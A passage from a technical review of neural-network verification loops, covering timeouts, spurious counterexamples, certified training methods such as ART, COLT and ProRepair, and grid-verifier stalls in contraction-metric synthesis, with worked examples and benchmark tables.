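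| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 20 s | 1,080 | 0% |
| TinyImageNet classifiers | 100 s | 200 | 11.5% |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 100 s | 200 | 20% |
| Image classifiers trained to be provable | 360 s on average | 60 | 36.7% |
| Vision transformers | 100 s | 200 | 38.5% |

In the ACAS Xu row, three tools now settle all 186 problems in under two minutes each, including rule φ₇, which timed out for Katz and colleagues in 2017. For small networks with few inputs, a timeout is now often a sign that the tool is outdated or the time limit is tight.

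The image benchmarks are hard partly by design. For CIFAR-100, the proposers removed the images that basic linear bounds could already verify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images that an attack succeeded on. The shares therefore describe the difficult remainder, not a typical network. But a repair loop also tends to end up with problems like these, because training has removed the violations that were easy to find and left little slack.

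### What the loop can do next

The loop can stop and report failure, which avoids spending more time and claims nothing false. The verifier's partial result may still be good enough for some uses. For example, a final lower bound of −0.03 proves that g ≥ −0.03 on all of X. Some methods instead certify only the parts of X where the verifier's proof succeeded.

If the network may already be correct, a better response is to hold its parameters fixed and verify it for longer, as Preciado did in an experiment. Data from a real training loop support this. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, collected 680 verification problems from a loop that trains a Lyapunov function for a spacecraft docking controller. They gave each problem 5 seconds. If it timed out, they split the widest input range in half and gave each half 7.5 seconds,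 increasing the limit by a factor of 1.5 with each further split, up to 1,200 seconds in total. Only 189 problems needed no split. Of the other 491, an ordinary verifier solved 489, in 84 seconds on average. A loop that treated every 5-second timeout as a failure would have abandoned or retrained many networks unnecessarily.

Given more time, a complete verifier will eventually settle the question, but it may have to check the 10 billion boxes above first. If the slack is exactly 0, input splitting alone may never finish, because the bound on the box around the worst point can stay below 0 at every width. Splitting on ReLUs and solving the linear pieces exactly avoids this in theory. Since tools fail on different problems, running another verifier on the same candidate can be more useful than doubling the time limit.

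The verifier can also use the extra time to look for a violation. Zhang and colleagues first examine the subproblems that seem most likely to contain one, judging by how often the verifier has already split them and how negative their lower bounds are. On 690 problems, this ordering was up to 25 times faster than existing methods for handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster for CIFAR-10, with the largest gains on networks that break the rule. These cases matter most to the training step, since a genuine counterexample lets the loop continue as usual.

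#### Reusing earlier proof work

A second attempt can reuse work from the first. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that saves its unresolved subproblems and starts from them on a later, related problem. This usually saves a lot of time but can slow the search if too many subproblems accumulate.

Elsaleh and colleagues instead save conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has ruled out. Suppose one ReLU receives x and another receives x + 1. The first passes its input on only when x ≥ 0, and the second outputs 0 only when x ≤ −1, so the two cannot happen together. The verifier records this combination and skips it whenever it recurs. The record stays valid for a new problem if the network is the same and the permitted inputs and forbidden outputs are the same or narrower. Halving an input range meets this condition, so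 the verifier can reuse all the earlier conflicts on both halves.

On the 491 spacecraft problems, reuse reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a speed-up of 1.92, and solved the two that the ordinary verifier had missed. The average excludes the 189 problems that needed no cut, where there was nothing to reuse. A separate test measured how much an image of a handwritten digit can change before its classification changes. Reuse made this 1.35 times faster and raised the number of images solved within the time limit from 160 to 185 out of 1,000.

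Retraining makes the saved conflicts invalid. If it changes the second ReLU's input from x + 1 to x − 1, the combination becomes possible for every x from 0 up to 1. A verifier that kept the old conflict would skip those inputs and could miss a violation among them. The speed-up of 1.92 therefore applies to verifying a single candidate, not to the next round of the loop. The list of cuts that worked before can safely carry over to a new network, because the verifier recomputes every bound and uses the list only to decide where to cut. Elsaleh and colleagues mention earlier tools that do this.

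#### Training without a counterexample

The loop can also train on the part of X where the verifier's result is least certain, for example the open box with the lowest bound. This gives the training step a region to work on, but the low bound may come from a loose approximation rather than the network's behaviour. In the two-input example, the first bound was −2.1, yet the point behind it was harmless. If g is already at least 0 at the chosen point, the usual constraint g ≥ 0 changes nothing there, so training has an effect only if it requires a higher value or raises the verifier's lower bound directly. Zhang and colleagues use their ranking only to order the search, so their speed-ups are not evidence that training on such regions works.

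Retraining for more slack addresses the cause more directly. In the uniform five-input example, raising the slack from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the number of boxes from 10 billion to 3.2 million. However, J rises because the network has to move further than the rule requires, and the verifier must check the new network from the start. Raising g is not enough by itself, because slack helps only if it grows faster than the looseness. If training multiplies all the network's outputs by 5, the slack of a rule like φ₂ grows fivefold, but so does c, so cD/s and the number of boxes stay the same.

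Certified training tries to achieve this by including the verifier's bounds in the training loss, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Ladner and colleagues give results for six image classifiers trained this way, each checked on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Alpha-beta-CROWN timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, about 5%. The worst case was a widened network for CIFAR-10. It classified more images correctly than the narrower version (85.4% versus 83.5%), but the timeout rate rose from 6.6% to 14.3%, and the share of images with a proved correct classification fell from 66.0% to 60.3%.

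## What does retraining on a spurious counterexample do?

Retraining on a spurious counterexample usually achieves nothing, because the network already satisfies the rule at that input and an ordinary training loss has no error to correct there. It has an effect only if the training step uses the verifier's approximation instead of the network's own output. Training then changes the network until the approximation also satisfies the rule, which makes a proof easier but can reduce accuracy.

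### Testing the reported point

Running the network once on the reported input usually shows whether a counterexample is real. If the output satisfies the property being verified, the counterexample is spurious, whether it came from a loose bound or from numerical error in a solver.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two outputs, y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2.5). The rule is that y₂ must exceed y₁, so g = y₂ − y₁. The second ReLU always receives a positive input and needs no approximation. The first receives anything from −2 to 2, so the verifier bounds it from above by the line (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1. This gives

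g ≥ (x₁ + x₂ + 2.5) − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − 1 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5.

This bound reaches its lowest value, −0.5, at the corner (−1, −1). The network actually outputs y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5 there, so g is 0.5 and the violation is spurious.

Some reports contain no input that the loop could test. In the interval example from the first section, the "violation" is a point in the hidden layer where both ReLUs output 1. No real input produces that point, because the first ReLU's output always exceeds the second's by exactly 1.

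A network can still break its specification when the verifier's counterexample is spurious. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy driving system that scores two actions, "report" and "ignore", from an object's speed and angle. For objects in front of the car that are not moving away, "report" must score higher. Interval bounds allow a "report" score as low as −4.25 and an "ignore" score as high as 7.625, an apparent violation of 11.875. No input produces both scores at once, but the network does break the rule, with a worst real violation of 6.375 at speed 5 and angle 0.5.

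### Discarding the report or storing the input

The simplest response is to discard the report, which leaves the loop without a new constraint, just as after a timeout.

Storing the input as training data changes little. A typical penalty for violations is the hinge loss

ReLU(m − g(θ, x̂)),

where x̂ is the reported input and m the training margin. Once g(θ, x̂) is at least m, the loss is zero. Above m its gradient is zero too, so gradient descent gets no direction from it. In the two-input example g is 0.5 at the reported corner, far above a margin of 10⁻⁴. The procedure of Zavatteri and colleagues, which moves a faulty output to the nearest permitted value, doesn't help either. The nearest permitted output is the one the network already gives, and the squared error is again zero.

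Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches exactly zero, so a stored point would still push the network towards greater confidence there, but that push does not target the approximation that caused the report. With a hinge loss, the whole update comes from the task loss J, and if J moves the parameters back towards the original faulty network, the slack can shrink. The stored point's one use is to resist later updates that would turn the false violation into a real one. It cannot restart a loop that has stopped at a correct but unproved network, where every stored hinge loss is zero.

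### Refining the approximation

Refinement makes the verifier's approximation of the network more precise, without changing the network itself, until the reported violation disappears or turns out to be real. In classical program verification, this is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) applies it by merging neurons to produce a smaller network that is easier to verify. If the smaller network produces a spurious counterexample, the method splits some of the merged neurons, chosen so that this input no longer counts as a violation.

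Yang and colleagues refine without a concrete input, because their setting makes one hard to construct. They add the assumption that the rule fails to everything the verifier already knows, and work out where a violation could still be. In the two-input example:

- A violation needs 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≤ 0, or x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3.
- Within the permitted box, this leaves only points with x₁ between −1 and 0 and x₂ between −1 and −2/3. The input of the uncertain ReLU, x₁ − x₂, now ranges only from −1/3 to 1.
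- The upper line for the narrower range is 0.75(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, which fits more closely.
- The new bound is g ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25, and its lowest value is 0.25.

Any violation would have to lie in the remaining region, where g is positive, so the rule holds everywhere. Linear programming automates the second step by minimising and maximising each input and each uncertain ReLU input. The proof did not require retraining or otherwise changing the network.

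However, the method repeats these steps only up to a fixed number of rounds and may end without an answer. Refinement can also make verification slower. According to *nnenum* (2021), which presents a verifier of that name, this happens when the classical scheme is applied directly to neural networks, because approximation errors build up from layer to layer. The tool needed many further optimisations before refinement helped.

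### Training on the verifier's bound

The remaining response treats the invented violation as if it were real. Divide X into boxes B₁, …, Bₙ and let lb(θ, B) be the verifier's lower bound on g over box B. Li and colleagues train on the loss

L(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ReLU(−lb(θ, Bᵢ)).

The bound is computed from the parameters by matrix products and other simple operations, so gradient descent can raise it. If the loss is zero on all the boxes at once, every lower bound is at least 0 and the property holds on X. A zero loss on one training batch proves the property only on the boxes in that batch. Training can reduce the loss by raising g itself or by tightening the network's bounds. This is certified training, which the previous section mentioned as a way to make timeouts rarer.

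The interval example shows what the formula can and cannot do. Give its single ReLU an adjustable weight w, so that the network computes w·ReLU(x) and

g(w,x) = w·ReLU(x + 1) − w·ReLU(x) − 0.5.

For x between 0 and 1, the true value is w − 0.5, so the rule holds for every w of at least 0.5. When w is positive, the interval bound on a piece of width h is (1 − h)w − 0.5.

On the whole interval, h is 1, the bound is −0.5 and the loss is 0.5, whatever w is, so the gradient is zero and can't guide training. Interval bounds on the two copies can't give more than −0.5 for any network, because the first term covers inputs from 1 to 2, the second covers inputs from 0 to 1, and both ranges include 1. The lowest output on the first range is therefore at most the output at 1, which is at most the highest output on the second.

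Cutting the interval in half makes the loss useful. Suppose w is 0.8. The rule holds with a slack of 0.3, but the bound on each half is 0.5 · 0.8 − 0.5 = −0.1, so the loss is 0.1. Its gradient is −0.5, and with a learning rate of 0.1 each step raises w by 0.05. After four steps w is 1 and both bounds are 0, which proves the rule. If 0.8 was the weight that fitted the data, retraining has worsened the fit by raising the output at input 2 from 1.6 to 2.

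Finer pieces reduce that price:

| Pieces | Smallest w that the bound can prove | Change needed from w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No change is enough |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.667 | None |
| 8 | 0.571 | None |

So for this network, splitting the interval into quarters would have been better than retraining. More generally, a loop that trains on the bound without first refining it may change a network that a tighter bound would have verified.

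The task loss can also stop training before the verifier finds a proof. If we add a task loss J = (w − 0.8)² and give the bound loss a weight λ, the total loss on the two halves is lowest at w = 0.8 + λ/4, as long as this is below 1. With λ = 0.4, training settles at w = 0.9, where the bound loss is still 0.05. The gradients cancel there, so the loop stalls again, this time without any discrete counterexample. A weight of at least 0.8 would prevent this in the example, but for a real network nobody knows the right weight in advance.

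### ART and latent adversarial examples

Lin and colleagues extended training on such bounds, already used for image classifiers, to rules over large input regions. Their method, ART, alternates between training and cutting. It takes a gradient step to lower the sum of the task loss and the bound loss, then halves the boxes with the largest bound loss, each along the coordinate that seems to affect the loss most. In the driving example, one cut along each input lowers the worst apparent violation from 11.875 to 9.125. The real maximum stays at 6.375, so the cuts halve the looseness from 5.5 to 2.75. After 11 rounds of training and cutting, there were 76 boxes and the loss was zero.

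Lin and colleagues tested ART on the ACAS Xu networks and on 500 safety rules for a network that predicts vehicle collisions. They also ran it without cutting:

| Measure | With cutting | Without cutting |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe, of 36 unsafe ACAS Xu networks | 100% | 94.44% |
| Mean accuracy on those networks | 96.10% | 94.45% |
| Collision rules proved | 481 of 500 | 420 of 500 |
| Accuracy on the collision task | 96.83% | 86.3% |

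Cutting improved both the proofs and the accuracy, as expected from the table for w. On ACAS Xu, it raised the average training time only from 58 to 69 seconds. On the collision task, ART stopped at a local minimum with 19 rules unproved. The main criticism of ART in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) is that training isn't guaranteed to reach a loss of zero, which would prove the rule.

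Lin and colleagues also compared ART with an ordinary counterexample loop on eight ACAS Xu networks. They trained on genuine counterexamples from a verifier and stopped after 20 passes because they saw no further improvement. Most of the resulting networks still broke their rules, and some had lost much of their accuracy. Better versions of the loop exist. In the experiments of Boetius and colleagues, an early-exit loop repaired all 34 networks that broke φ₂, although the eight networks in the ART comparison had to satisfy a wider range of rules.

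*Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses* (Balunovic and Vechev, 2020) addresses the same kind of violation with a method called COLT. An attack searches inside the verifier's approximation of a hidden layer for a point that makes the proof fail, and training then corrects the network at that point instead of minimising the bound directly. These points, called latent adversarial examples, need not correspond to any input. In the interval example, the point where both ReLUs output 1 would be a latent adversarial example.

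An attack may miss the worst point in the approximation, so a COLT loss of zero is not a proof, and the verifier still has to check the finished network. Using an attack does let COLT train on individual points, as ordinary adversarial training does. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255, COLT reached 78.4% accuracy and proved 60.5% of test images robust. The best competing results at the time were 71.5% and 54.0%. These figures are dated, but they showed that training on points no input can produce could improve both accuracy and provable robustness.

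### Certified training for controllers

More recent work uses the method mainly for control systems, where rules must hold on all of X, a large region of states. Li and colleagues argue against relying on counterexamples alone because loops that do so often need a specially designed initial network, and the final network may be hard to verify.

Their alternative keeps a list of boxes that together cover X and trains on the loss L above. When training fails to raise the bound on some box to 0, the method replaces that box with its two halves, cut by the same rules as in verification. An attack can search the boxes for genuine counterexamples at the same time, and the method adds their loss to L as a safeguard. This is close to ART, but with the faster and tighter bounds of a current verifier.

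For a two-dimensional quadrotor model, a network trained this way was 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. But Li and colleagues don't report how much longer training took or whether the controller performed equally well.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) drops the separate verifier. A barrier certificate is a function B of a system's state that proves the system never enters an unsafe state. B must be positive on all unsafe states and at most 0 on all initial states, and it must decrease as the system moves from any state where B is 0. If B starts at or below 0, it can then never become positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

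The method passes whole sets of states through the network and computes an upper and a lower bound on the result. For some small ε > 0, the loss is the sum of three parts:

- max(0, ε − lower bound of B on the unsafe states);
- max(0, upper bound of B on the initial states);
- max(0, ε + upper bound of the rate of change of B), added up over small sets that cover all states where B is 0.

A total of zero proves all three conditions. The third is the hardest to compute, because the states where B is 0 move whenever training changes the network. The method therefore has to find them again in every gradient step, by dividing up the state space and discarding pieces on which B cannot be 0. Verification is still part of the loop, but it now runs inside each gradient step and is fast enough to repeat thousands of times.

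Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks with ten random initial networks each, and every run produced a valid certificate. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, succeeded in all runs on ten of the benchmarks. The table gives average times in seconds and success rates for some of the most informative cases:

| Benchmark | Dimensions | Set-based training | FOSSIL |
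|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 s, 100% | 12.2 s, 70% |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 s, 100% | 47.7 s, 80% |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 s, 100% | 5.7 s, 90% |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 s, 100% | 0.5 s, 100% |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s, 100% | 0.1 s, 100% |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13, including the last two in the table. When its first or second candidate is correct, running a separate verifier takes little time, and bounding whole sets in every training step is unnecessary work. Set-based training has the advantage when the loop would otherwise need many rounds, as on the eight-dimensional Peruffo system, where FOSSIL needed 17 rounds on average.

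The perfect success rate also depends on suitable settings. In tests on three benchmarks, Kranzlmüller and colleagues varied the network and how finely the method covers the states where B is 0. On the Exponential benchmark, a network with a single linear layer failed in every run, and larger networks succeeded in at most 90% of runs. On the Lyapunov benchmark, a network with one nonlinear layer never succeeded with the coarsest cover but always did with two of the finer ones. With the wrong settings, the loss would never reach zero, and the user could not tell whether the system was unsafe, the network too simple or the cover too coarse.

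### The price of an easier proof

The case for training on the bound is that training can continue when there is no genuine counterexample, and that it works towards what the verifier has to prove. The ART, quadrotor and barrier results all support this, though they come from fairly small networks or systems with few dimensions.

The main objection to retraining on spurious counterexamples is lost accuracy. The accuracy of ART's collision network fell from 99.87% to 96.83%, and COLT's 78.4% on CIFAR-10 is far below what ordinary classifiers achieve. Part of the loss is unavoidable, since a network that breaks a rule has to change. On ACAS Xu, Lin and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the original networks, so correcting a faulty output could count as an error. Another part of the loss comes from loose bounds, and cutting reduces it. Without cutting, the collision network would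 have lost 13.6 percentage points instead of 3. The objection hardly applies to barrier certificates, because the network only has to satisfy the rule and any valid certificate proves safety equally well.

Tighter approximations don't always give better training. For image classifiers, researchers found that training with crude interval bounds often led to more provable networks than training with tighter ones. Jovanović and colleagues concluded that how smoothly the bound responds to changes in the network's parameters also matters.

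DeepPoly, the verifier that both Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues use, gives tight bounds that can change abruptly during training. For a ReLU whose input z ranges from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, it uses either 0 or z as the lower line, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. With ℓ = −1, it uses 0 when u is just below 1 and z when u is just above 1. If a training step moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower line at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1. The loss may then jump even though the network has barely changed, and the gradient computed before the step doesn't reflect this jump. The interval lower bound for the same ReLU stays at 0.

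A verifier can avoid this particular jump by optimising the slope of the lower line instead of switching between two values, but each step then takes more computation. The paradox also concerns replacing one type of approximation with another, whereas cutting the boxes into smaller ones keeps the same type, and this clearly helped in the ART experiments. Smaller boxes are practical for five inputs but not for the thousands of pixels in an image, which may be why the paradox matters most for image classifiers.

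### Using the approximation only to find real violations

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis and Property Refinement* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses linear bounds without training on spurious violations. For each unproved box, the method finds the point where the verifier's linear lower bound is lowest and runs the network on it. If the violation is real, the method trains on that point. It then splits every box that remains unproved along the coordinate that affects the bound most. Spurious points therefore lead to smaller boxes, where the bound is tighter and its lowest point is more likely to be a real violation.

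The training step also uses bounds. The method splits the network into early layers, which turn an input into a list of features, and final layers, which turn the features into a decision. For each real counterexample, it looks for a small box of feature values on which the final layers provably obey the rule. It starts with a box around the current features, computes linear bounds on it and uses them to choose which way to move the centre, until the whole box is safe. Training then brings the counterexample's features close to the centre of that box by adjusting only the early layers, so the box remains safe. A loose bound may make the method reject a good box or choose one further away than necessary, but it can't make the method retrain on an input that the network already handled correctly.

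Ma and colleagues report that their tool ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks in their test on φ₂, in at most 21 seconds each. APRNN, an earlier method that solves one large linear program, repaired 8. Boetius and colleagues count only 34 networks that break φ₂, so two of the 36 may not have needed repair. APRNN is also a weak baseline here, since Boetius and colleagues' early-exit loop repaired all 34.

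Linear bounds have difficulty proving rules over large regions, so ProRepair also calls a complete verifier when the number of boxes passes 100, and again each time it doubles. In 32 of the 36 repairs, the final number of boxes was between 101 and 142, between 202 and 268, or between 413 and 445. Since most repairs ended so soon after one of these calls, the complete verifier probably supplied most of the final proofs.

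In tests on image classifiers, where the rule covered a small region around one image, ProRepair lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 2 on traffic signs. Ma and colleagues give no accuracy after repair for ACAS Xu, because the original training and test data are not public. Lin and colleagues also lacked this data, so they sampled new inputs and labelled them with the original networks. Without a similar check, the 36 repairs show that ProRepair can make the ACAS Xu networks provably obey φ₂, but not how much of their other behaviour it preserves.

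## Why can the loop freeze on a network that is already correct?

The loop can freeze on a correct network because the verifier may need a larger margin than training provides. Training stops changing the parameters once every stored point reaches the training margin m. If the verifier cannot prove the network correct with that margin, it rejects the same network in every round.

The most detailed analysis of this failure is in Victor Preciado's *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, one of the two November 2026 papers with termination proofs.

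### The property that the loop proves

Preciado's loop proves that the trajectories of a system converge. The state x moves with velocity f(x). A contraction metric assigns each state a matrix M(x), which defines how distance is measured near that state. Under this measure, neighbouring trajectories approach each other at a rate of at least λ, even where the ordinary distance between them temporarily grows.

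Let A be the matrix of derivatives of f, and Ṁ the rate at which M changes along a trajectory. M is a contraction metric if the matrix

C = Ṁ + AᵀM + MA + 2λM

has no positive eigenvalue anywhere in X. The satisfaction value g is therefore minus the largest eigenvalue of C. (Preciado uses the opposite sign and writes ε for m.) The parameters θ determine M, and there is no task loss J, because M has no purpose except to satisfy this condition.

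The main test system has two state variables between −2 and 2, with f(x) = (−x₁, x₁² − x₂) and λ = 0.4. If M is β times the identity matrix, which is ordinary distance up to a constant, then

g = 2β(0.6 − |x₁|).

Ordinary distance therefore fails wherever |x₁| is above 0.6, and the loop has to find a different M.

### What the grid verifier demands

The verifier evaluates g on a grid of points. The covering radius τ is the greatest distance from any point in X to its nearest grid point. The verifier also computes a Lipschitz constant L for g, so g can fall by at most Lτ between a grid point and the points it covers. It reports a proof if

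g(θ, xᵢ) ≥ Lτ at every grid point xᵢ,

since g is then at least 0 everywhere. Otherwise it returns grid points where g is below Lτ.

The verifier's lower bound on g is the smallest grid value minus Lτ. The smallest grid value is never below the true minimum, so the looseness e is at most Lτ. A network with slack of at least Lτ is therefore certain to pass, though one with less may still pass if the grid misses the lowest points of g.

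Many of the returned points are not counterexamples, because g lies between 0 and Lτ there. L is only an upper bound, which the verifier computes from the coefficients of M and f when both are polynomials. If this bound is loose, the verifier requires more slack than necessary.

The 2022 survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* criticises Lipschitz checks for assuming the worst possible variation between sampled points. It adds that a check run after training does little to guide it. Running the check in every round addresses the second criticism only if training requires g to be higher at the returned points than it already is.

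### The stall band

Suppose L is 10 and τ is 0.01, so that the verifier demands 0.10, while training demands only m = 0.05. Training produces a network for which g is at least 0.07 on all of X and exactly 0.07 at one grid point. The property holds, but the loop makes no progress:

- The verifier finds the value 0.07, rejects the network and returns the grid points where g is below 0.10.
- The loop stores these points, but the hinge loss ReLU(0.05 − g) is zero at all of them.
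- Training has no gradient to follow, so the verifier receives the same network again.

The stall band is the range of slack from m to Lτ, here 0.05 to 0.10, and it exists whenever m is less than Lτ. More data cannot move the network out of the band, because the loss is zero at every point in X that the verifier could return.

Halving τ to 0.005 lowers the verifier's threshold to 0.05, so the same network passes without retraining. With two state variables, this takes about four times as many grid points.

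The example depends on g being at least 0.07 on all of X. If g were that high only at the grid points, it could fall to −0.03 between them, and a finer grid might reveal a real violation.

The optimiser also affects whether the loop freezes. These experiments use Adam, which averages past gradients and so can keep moving the parameters for a while after the gradient has vanished. Preciado's loop resets those averages at the start of each round. Without the reset, the parameters might drift out of the stall band, though the drift would not be directed towards a proof.

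### Raising the margin to meet the demand

An obvious remedy is to tie m to the margin the verifier requires. After each rejection, Preciado's loop sets m to γLτ, with γ = 1.3, unless the original margin is already larger. In the example, m becomes 0.13 and the loss at the lowest point becomes 0.06, so training can update the network again.

However, L belongs to the network, so it changes when training changes the network. Multiplying M by a constant c multiplies g by c and L by c as well. The loop can then continue like this:

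| Round | Smallest g | L | Verifier demands | Next training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 80 | 0.80 | 1.04 |

Every network in the table meets the previous round's training margin, but the verifier rejects them all because the slack divided by L is always 0.007 and, with τ = 0.01, the ratio must be at least 0.01. Preciado proves that this can go on forever if the model can represent every enlarged copy of M. The proof shows that training could respond this way, but it doesn't establish that Adam would.

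The same ratio matters for image classifiers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain that if a classifier's scores have Lipschitz constant L, no change to the input smaller than the margin divided by √2·L can alter the classification. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, and distances between inputs and between scores are Euclidean. Scaling up the scores multiplies the margin and L by the same factor, so it doesn't enlarge the guaranteed radius. Most of the networks they describe avoid this problem by using layers that cannot amplify differences, which caps L at 1. Training can then enlarge the radius only by raising the margin.

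Preciado instead divides g by the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries. This doesn't change the sign of g, so the property stays the same. In the example with β, the trace is 2β and the normalised value is 0.6 − |x₁|, whatever β is. Scaling M no longer lowers the loss, so training has to change the shape of M. But changing the shape also changes L, which may rise faster than the slack, so a coupled margin can still fail after normalisation.

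Demanding extra slack does allow a faster convergence rate to be proved. If the verifier proves that g, before normalisation, is at least η everywhere, and b is an upper bound on the eigenvalues of M, then trajectories converge at a rate of λ + η/(2b). For one network in the experiments, η was 0.0187 and b was 5.93, which raised the proved rate from 0.4 to about 0.4016. With slack, the proof can also tolerate errors in the model f if the user has bounds on the error and its derivatives.

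### When the loop must end

A loop with this verifier must end under certain conditions. The grid is fixed and has N points. The training margin m is also fixed and is at least L̄τ, where L̄ is an upper bound on L for every network that the model can represent. Preciado makes three further assumptions:

- Some parameters θ* give g ≥ m at every point that may enter the training data.
- The training step always finds parameters with g ≥ m at all the stored points.
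- Whenever the verifier rejects a network, it returns at least one grid point where g really is below Lτ.

Then g ≥ m ≥ L̄τ ≥ Lτ at every stored grid point, so the verifier cannot return a stored point again. Each rejection therefore adds a new grid point to the data. After at most N rounds the data contain the whole grid, and the network passes.

Requiring m to be at least L̄τ rules out the stall band, but this requirement may be too strong. Keeping the parameters within a ball makes L̄ finite, but L̄ can still be so large that no network in the ball reaches the margin, and then the first assumption fails. The experiments also train on random points and perturbed copies that lie off the grid, so for the assumption to cover them, θ* would have to reach m on all of X.

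Gradient training doesn't guarantee the second assumption. The third can fail when a verifier rounds its results conservatively, because it may then return a point that training has already corrected.

The proof doesn't cover coupled margins. It would extend to them if L never grew by more than a factor of γ in one round, since reaching γLτ with the old L would then be enough for the new L. It would also need some network to meet each new margin. The training step doesn't ensure either condition. The bound on the number of rounds is also far too large to be useful in practice. N is 14,641 for the coarse grid in the experiments and about 4 million for the fine one, while each run had at most 12 rounds of retraining.

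### Coarse and fine grids

In the main experiment M has nine parameters, and its entries are polynomials in x₁ and x₂. Training starts with 500 random points and takes up to 500 gradient steps per round. The verifier returns up to 60 of the worst grid points each time, and the loop adds five perturbed copies of each. Preciado ran each version with 20 random seeds, using the normalised g throughout:

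| Grid | τ | Training margin | Proved | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 × 121 | 0.0236 | Fixed at 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 121 × 121 | 0.0236 | Coupled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 2001 × 2001 | 0.0014 | Coupled | 19 | 0 | 1 |

"Diverged" means that L rose to more than 100 times its initial value, and "stalled" covers all other runs without a proof. Both labels describe only what happened within 12 rounds.

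On the coarse grid, the median training step took 0.003 seconds with the fixed margin and about 1 second with the coupled margin. The shorter time is what one would expect if the loss was already zero. Coupling restarted training, but L grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million, and the verifier's requirement grew with it. On the fine grid, the successful runs took a median of two rounds.

The ratio of slack to L explains most of this. For the 19 networks that passed on the fine grid, Preciado estimated ratios between 0.0016 and 0.0145, with a median of 0.0057. A network is certain to pass if τ is no larger than its ratio. The fine grid's τ is below all of these ratios and the coarse grid's is above them, so the coarse grid probably requires a higher ratio than this training method achieves, whatever margin is used. The fine grid has 273 times as many points as the coarse grid, but the median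 verification took only about five times as long, 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1.

The 19 stalled runs show that the training margin was below the margin needed for verification, as the stall band requires. They don't by themselves prove that the 19 frozen networks were correct. Proving that a particular network was correct would require verifying it on a finer grid, but an ablation, which changes one component at a time, gives indirect evidence that most of them were.

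### Neither remedy helped on the fine grid

The ablation used the same seeds and starting points on the fine grid. The table gives the number of runs that ended in a proof:

| Satisfaction value | Fixed margin | Coupled margin |
|---|---|---|
| g | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| g divided by the trace of M | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

With the normalised g and a fixed margin of 0.05, the loop went from 1 proof on the coarse grid to 20 on the fine one. Coupling and normalisation added no proofs. But the first row is weak evidence about coupling, because γLτ never exceeded the original margin in those runs, so the fixed and coupled versions were identical.

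Results in other settings were similar. On a damped pendulum, the fixed margin led to a proof in 20 of 20 runs and the coupled one in 19. On the coarse grid, all 20 coupled runs still diverged when the parameters were kept within a ball. Setting γ to 1.1, 1.3 or 2 produced no proofs in five short runs each, though these runs used an even coarser grid of 31 × 31 points. Preciado therefore recommends the two devices only as safeguards against specific failures. The results better support refining the grid before changing the margin.

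### Giving a frozen candidate more effort

Preciado also tested refinement without retraining. Three networks from the successful fine-grid runs failed on the coarse grid and then passed, unchanged, at 481, 961 and 1,921 points per axis. They had already passed at 2,001, so this result was almost certain, but it does show that correct networks were rejected only because of the grid.

In a neural version, a network with six hidden units computes M, and the grid has 8001 × 8001 points. The loop found a proof in 13 of 20 runs and diverged in the other seven. The 2001 × 2001 grid would reject 12 of those 13 networks, even though they are provably correct. The median L among the 13 was 413, compared with 8.6 for the polynomial models. Part of the difference may be real variation in g, and part may come from looser bounds.

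The loop can also freeze without a fixed grid. For a system with three state variables, Preciado used branch and bound with a limit of 12,000 boxes. The search proved the property in 11 of 20 runs. In the other nine, it reached the limit, retraining had zero loss and left the parameters unchanged, and the loop stopped.

In these runs, training required a normalised value of 0.005, which corresponds to at least 0.0015 before normalisation, while the verifier had to prove only 0.0001. Setting m above the stated requirement didn't prevent the freeze, because the bounds were still too loose when the verifier reached its box limit. The successful runs used a median of 10,230 boxes, so a somewhat higher limit might have settled some of the nine.

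Preciado tried a higher limit on another system, a published model of two connected generators in a power grid. The experiment covered three square regions of increasing size, with 20 runs on each. The loop first had a limit of 8,191 boxes per verification. Afterwards the final networks stayed fixed, and the verifier checked them again with up to 65,535 boxes:

| Half-width of the region | Proved with 8,191 boxes | Proved with 65,535 boxes |
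|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 0.5 | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
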